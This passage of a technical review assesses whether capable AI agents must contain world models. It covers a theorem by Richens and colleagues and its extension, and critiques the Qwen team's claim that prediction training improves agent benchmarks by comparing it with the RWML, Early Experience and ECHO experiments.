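Under these conditions, the agent's choices are enough to estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. If the agent can handle goals up to depth n, the estimate P̂ satisfies

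|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose saving a form on a website fails 30% of the time, and δ is 10%. If the agent can handle goals of depth 100, the estimate is within 7 percentage points of the true rate, and at depth 1,000 it is within about 2. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. Rare events are an exception. If saving fails only 1% of the time, the error at depth 100 can be 1.5 points, which is larger than the failure rate itself, so the agent's model may contain nothing useful about the failures.

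The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals. In the website example, the goal might be: "Either press the green button and then have at most k of the next 20 saves fail, or press the blue button and then have more than k fail." The agent can't affect how many saves fail, so the best it can do is pick the more likely alternative. When k is 5, the chance of more than five failures is 58%, so a good agent presses the blue button. When k is 6, the chance of six or fewer is 61%, so it presses the green one. From this switch, we can estimate the failure rate at roughly 25% to 30% without looking inside the agent or asking it for a prediction.

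Richens and colleagues tried a version of this method on agents in small random environments with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered fairly accurate models, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't extend to short-sighted agents, which care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices put no limits on the individual probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

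Language-model agents don't meet two of the theorem's conditions, because they choose their actions partly at random and see only part of the environment's state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to both cases, as long as the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proved that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't act at random, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to master.

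Cifuentes points out a limitation of the extension to hidden states. The goals still refer to the environment's true state, so an agent can reach one without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world. The agent in the proof also moves at random until it reaches the right state, which works because there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if speed mattered, as it does for an agent with a time limit.

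Real software violates other conditions of the theorem too. An agent can't return to the state before it sent an email, and the web's contents change every day. The theorem is a good reason to expect capable agents to know a lot about their environments, but it doesn't prove that agents like Qwen's do.

### Having a model and training on prediction

Even if the theorem covered every useful agent, it wouldn't show that training on prediction is the best way to make one. The proof applies to any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its training, so one that learned only from rewards for finishing tasks would have a model too. Richens and colleagues also state that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that an agent with a model can still perform badly because of planning errors.

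Agents can also improve a lot without getting better at the kind of prediction that Qwen trains. In one *ECHO* experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small agent's success on new terminal tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% but barely changed how well it predicted the terminal's output. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the agent was far from general. It may also have learned what matters about a result without learning to predict it word for word.

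The Qwen team makes a stronger claim in its introduction, that an agent able to predict the environment's response "can in principle perform no worse" than one that isn't. The team cites Richens and colleagues, who proved something different. A better argument is that an agent can always ignore a prediction that doesn't help. But predictions take time and tokens, and an agent doesn't always know which ones to ignore, so a confident mistake can mislead it. The finding that agents make poor use of a world model offered as a tool also counts against the claim.

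The remark is even less reliable as a claim about training, because training on prediction changes the same parameters that determine the model's actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports that after supervised fine-tuning to predict observations in the household game ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate as an agent there fell from 13.0% to 2.8%. Its score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell by 10 points. The Qwen team used reinforcement learning in its own experiment and got much better results.

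### Prediction training on seven benchmarks

The team trained the 35B intermediate checkpoint with reinforcement learning on single predictions, using the same kind of reward as for the world models. The model did not call a tool or carry out a task until the team tested it as an agent.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at a command line | 33.25 | 39.55 |
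| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix problems in real code projects | 64.47 | 67.86 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder tasks of the same kind | 42.18 | 47.42 |
| WideSearch, F1 by item | Collect facts from the web in a table | 33.38 | 46.17 |
| Claw-Eval | Everyday digital chores | 53.60 | 64.88 |
| QwenClawBench | Everyday digital chores | 39.76 | 49.43 |
| BFCL v4 | Call functions correctly | 62.29 | 71.25 |

All seven scores rose, which is unlikely to be luck. The team averaged scores over five attempts per task for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and three for both SWE-Bench tests and both OpenClaw tests, but made only one attempt for BFCL. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the gain there equals solving five or six more. On WideSearch, the model did about as well as the agent the team trained on live search. These results come from a single training run, so a repeat might produce somewhat different gains.

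The team is most interested in the last three benchmarks in the table because it considers them entirely outside the prediction training, which it says contained no OpenClaw or function-calling data "whatsoever". The benchmarks are new to the model, but the skills they test overlap with its training. Tool calls are one of the world model's seven domains, and the team's pool for reinforcement learning includes 4,156 recorded runs of them. Calling a tool through MCP is very similar to calling a function in BFCL, and OpenClaw's email and file tasks have a lot in common with the terminal and tool-call domains.

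The gains were uneven across the kinds of test in BFCL. The score rose from 67.5 to 83.0 on web search and from 47.3 to 60.4 on tasks that take several turns, but by only about 2 points on simpler function calls. Going by the weights that reproduce the team's averages, web search and multi-turn tasks account for almost 80% of the total gain. Web search is also one of the domains the world model simulates. The multi-turn gain is better evidence for the team's theory, because an action's later consequences matter most in those tasks. However, any training that improved the model's reasoning over long texts would also help with them.

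### The mail server

The team says the model improved because it learned to simulate an action's result before taking it. The team's main example is a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent has to configure Postfix, a program that receives and delivers email, to pass messages for `reading-group-join@local.edu` to Mailman, a program that manages mailing lists.

The team compared the model's behaviour before and after the prediction training. Both versions configured where Postfix should send the messages, and both got an error when Postfix rejected the address as an unknown user.

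Before the training, the model predicted that Postfix would choose a route for a message before checking whether the recipient existed. If that were true, the routing setting should have been enough. The model kept changing the route and alias settings until it ran out of time.

After the training, the model correctly predicted that Postfix would check the recipient first and reject the message without looking up the route. The model added the mailing list's addresses to Postfix's table of known local recipients, and its solution passed all the tests.

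The example shows how a correct prediction can save an agent from a long and useless search. But the error message already showed that the user was missing from the local recipient table, so the trained model may just have made better use of the message. The team also chose the example, and it doesn't seem to have reported how often each version succeeded in its five attempts at the task. A more convincing test would insert the correct prediction into the untrained model's reasoning and check whether that model then fixed the right setting.

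The team also checked the model's predictions across Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the turns in which its reasoning explicitly predicted the environment's response. The share of correct predictions was 69.9% before the training and 78.3% after it. The team calls this direct evidence that better prediction caused the higher benchmark scores.

The evidence is less direct than that, because each version of the model was predicting the results of its own actions. A stuck agent may keep wrongly predicting that its next fix will work, while an agent that finds the right fix will have more correct predictions for that reason alone. Better performance could therefore have caused the better predictions, or both could have come from better reasoning. The trained model might also have made more predictions about easy cases. The team could rule this out by having both versions predict the results of the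 same recorded actions.

### What the Qwen team didn't compare

The experiment's biggest weakness is that the team compares the trained model only with the checkpoint it started from. The team doesn't mention any earlier reinforcement learning on that checkpoint, so almost any demanding reinforcement learning might have made it a better agent, for example by teaching it to check its reasoning or follow instructions more closely.

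The team says learning to predict observations is useful because it requires reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and the ability to handle long texts, all of which agents need anyway. This makes it more plausible that the gains come from these general skills, in which case training on maths problems or questions about long documents might have worked just as well. The paper doesn't test this with a control run from the same checkpoint, using the same amount of reinforcement learning on that kind of material.

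The gain is also smaller when compared with the general model that Alibaba had already released. The paper reports that model's scores on two of the benchmarks in its simulator experiment, but omits the model from the table of results for prediction training.

| Model | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoint | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| Checkpoint after prediction training | 64.9 | 49.4 |
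| Released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.4 | 47.9 |

Prediction training brought the checkpoint to about the level that Qwen's usual training had already reached. This is impressive because the model didn't practise any agent tasks. But prediction training may have given the model only abilities that the usual training would have provided anyway. The team could test whether prediction adds anything new by giving the released model the same prediction training.

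The team calls its method a warm-up, which implies that agent training comes next, and says that it "increases the upper bound of downstream agent performance". But the team tested the model straight after the warm-up, so the experiment can't show what the upper bound is. A warm-up can give a model a large head start that disappears during agent training, if that training would have taught it the same things.

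The results also don't apply directly to the open Qwen-AgentWorld model, which went through all three stages of world-model training, not just the last. The team doesn't seem to have published scores for how well the open model performs as an agent.

### An experiment with a control run

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* fills some of these gaps on a smaller scale. Its method, RWML, resembles Qwen's. A model acts in an environment, then practises predicting the results of its own recorded actions. It reasons before each prediction and gets a reward if the prediction is close enough in meaning to the real result. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B for τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses tools and talks to a simulated customer.

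They also trained a control model on the same data for the same amount of time, but rewarded it only for writing its answer in the right format. The table shows success rates in percent, and most rows are averages over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Supervised prediction | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
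| Agent training | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Supervised prediction, then agent training | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then agent training | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RWML helped much more than the reward for format, so the gains didn't come merely from reading the recordings or writing tidier answers. But this comparison doesn't show whether another difficult task would have helped as much as prediction. A model can learn a format quickly, and once all of its attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing more from this kind of reinforcement learning.

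The last three rows test prediction as a true warm-up. RWML raised the final score by 6.9 points in ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ²-Bench, compared with agent training alone. However, the models with the warm-up had more training in total, and the researchers don't report results for the same amount of extra agent training. In ALFWorld, agent training alone was also far more effective than prediction alone.

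The benefit of combining RWML with agent training is less clear under τ²-Bench's official settings, in which GPT-4.1 plays the customer and the agent may take up to 100 steps. Agent training alone scored 38.0, RWML alone scored 45.3, and RWML followed by agent training scored 46.0. The 0.7-point difference between the last two is well within the variation between runs.

Some of the improvement came from fewer wasted actions. After RWML, the share of invalid or inefficient actions in ALFWorld fell from 59.3% to 39.5%, and the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. Knowing which commands an environment accepts is world knowledge, but a more modest kind than planning several steps ahead requires.

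The experiment partly answers the objection from Sun and colleagues that an agent gains little by predicting details it could get by calling a tool. For τ²-Bench, the researchers replaced values in the tools' replies, such as customers' names, with descriptions of the type of data, so the model learned which fields a reply would have but not what was in them. It became a better agent, so predicting the form of a reply seems useful even if predicting the exact details isn't.

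RWML's results also depended on how its predictions were rewarded. When the researchers used a judge model to give the rewards, as the Qwen team did, ALFWorld success fell to 3.6% when the judge could give partial scores and reached only 14.5% when it graded pass or fail. The judge sometimes rewarded predictions that showed no understanding of the game. Qwen's more detailed criteria and stronger starting model may have helped it avoid this problem. The researchers also trained and tested each model in the same kind of environment, so their results don't support Qwen's broader claim that the benefits carry over to new kinds.

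### Predicting the results of worse actions

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined prediction with imitation of experts. An agent that only copies experts never sees what happens when it makes a mistake. The researchers therefore took situations from expert demonstrations, had the agent propose other actions, and recorded the results. For example, the agent might enter an invalid date when booking a flight and get an error message.

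The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the agent's model to predict these results, then trained it to copy the experts' actions. They report that this worked better than imitation alone across eight environments. In ALFWorld, it raised the success rate from 78.1% to 82.8% on familiar kinds of task and from 64.1% to 70.3% on unfamiliar ones.

The RWML researchers repeated the comparison and found much smaller gains. The two ALFWorld scores rose from 84.9% to 85.6% and from 77.6% to 78.1%, and the average on τ²-Bench fell from 43.7% to 43.3%. These differences are all within the variation between runs. Their imitation-only agent already did better in ALFWorld than the original one, which left less room for learning to predict to improve it.

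These results make the collapse after supervised prediction in ALFWorld seem less alarming, because the model recovered when it went on to learn from experts or from task rewards. Supervised prediction may therefore be harmless early in training, even though it works poorly as the last stage.

### Predicting while learning to act

*ECHO*, from Microsoft Research, adds prediction to ordinary agent training as a second objective:

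loss = loss on actions + 0.05 × loss on predicting the terminal's output

With the extra objective, even a failed attempt teaches the model how the terminal responds. The researchers trained each starting model with and without this objective, keeping the tasks, number of steps and other settings the same. This comparison is fairer than Qwen's because both versions get the same amount of agent training.

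| Starting model | New tasks like those in training, without prediction | With prediction | Terminal-Bench 2.0, without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B after expert demonstrations | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

The Qwen team cites this work as independent validation and says that prediction roughly doubled performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That is true for two of the three models, but they started from very low scores. The 8B model solved about two more tasks out of 89, and the 14B model solved about five more.

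Learning to predict gave the model already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations almost no gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but improved its score on the researchers' own tasks by almost 10 points. This model is probably the closest match to Qwen's intermediate checkpoint, which had also been fine-tuned.

The researchers also tested every model's predictions on the same 2,168 recorded runs, all by a different and stronger agent, as the Qwen team should have done. On tasks like those in training, the 8B model's average loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 75% to 93%. On less familiar tasks, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32.

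The model with expert demonstrations also became much better at prediction, yet its Terminal-Bench score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that hard tasks also require strategy, such as knowing which command to try first and when to stop, and that an agent doesn't learn all of this by learning how a terminal responds.

Too much weight on prediction also did harm. At four times the usual weight, training could collapse into runs whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. Qwen's method avoids this problem because the actions come from recordings, so the model can't choose actions just because their results are easy to predict.

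Finally, the researchers turned off the task rewards and continued training their best 8B model on prediction alone. At the best point in each training run, its success rate had risen by 3.8 percentage points on tasks like those in its earlier training. It had also risen by 10.0 points on Python tasks and 5.2 on mixed terminal tasks, but had fallen by 3.9 on another terminal benchmark. For these three less familiar sets, they had to remove attempts with badly formed tool calls, because otherwise the model could learn to predict its own failures.

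They suspect that the difference lies in how closely the output relates to the agent's next decision. When a Python script fails, the error message often points to the line that needs fixing. But predicting the visible output teaches the agent much less about what to do next if the task depends on settings and background processes that the terminal doesn't show.
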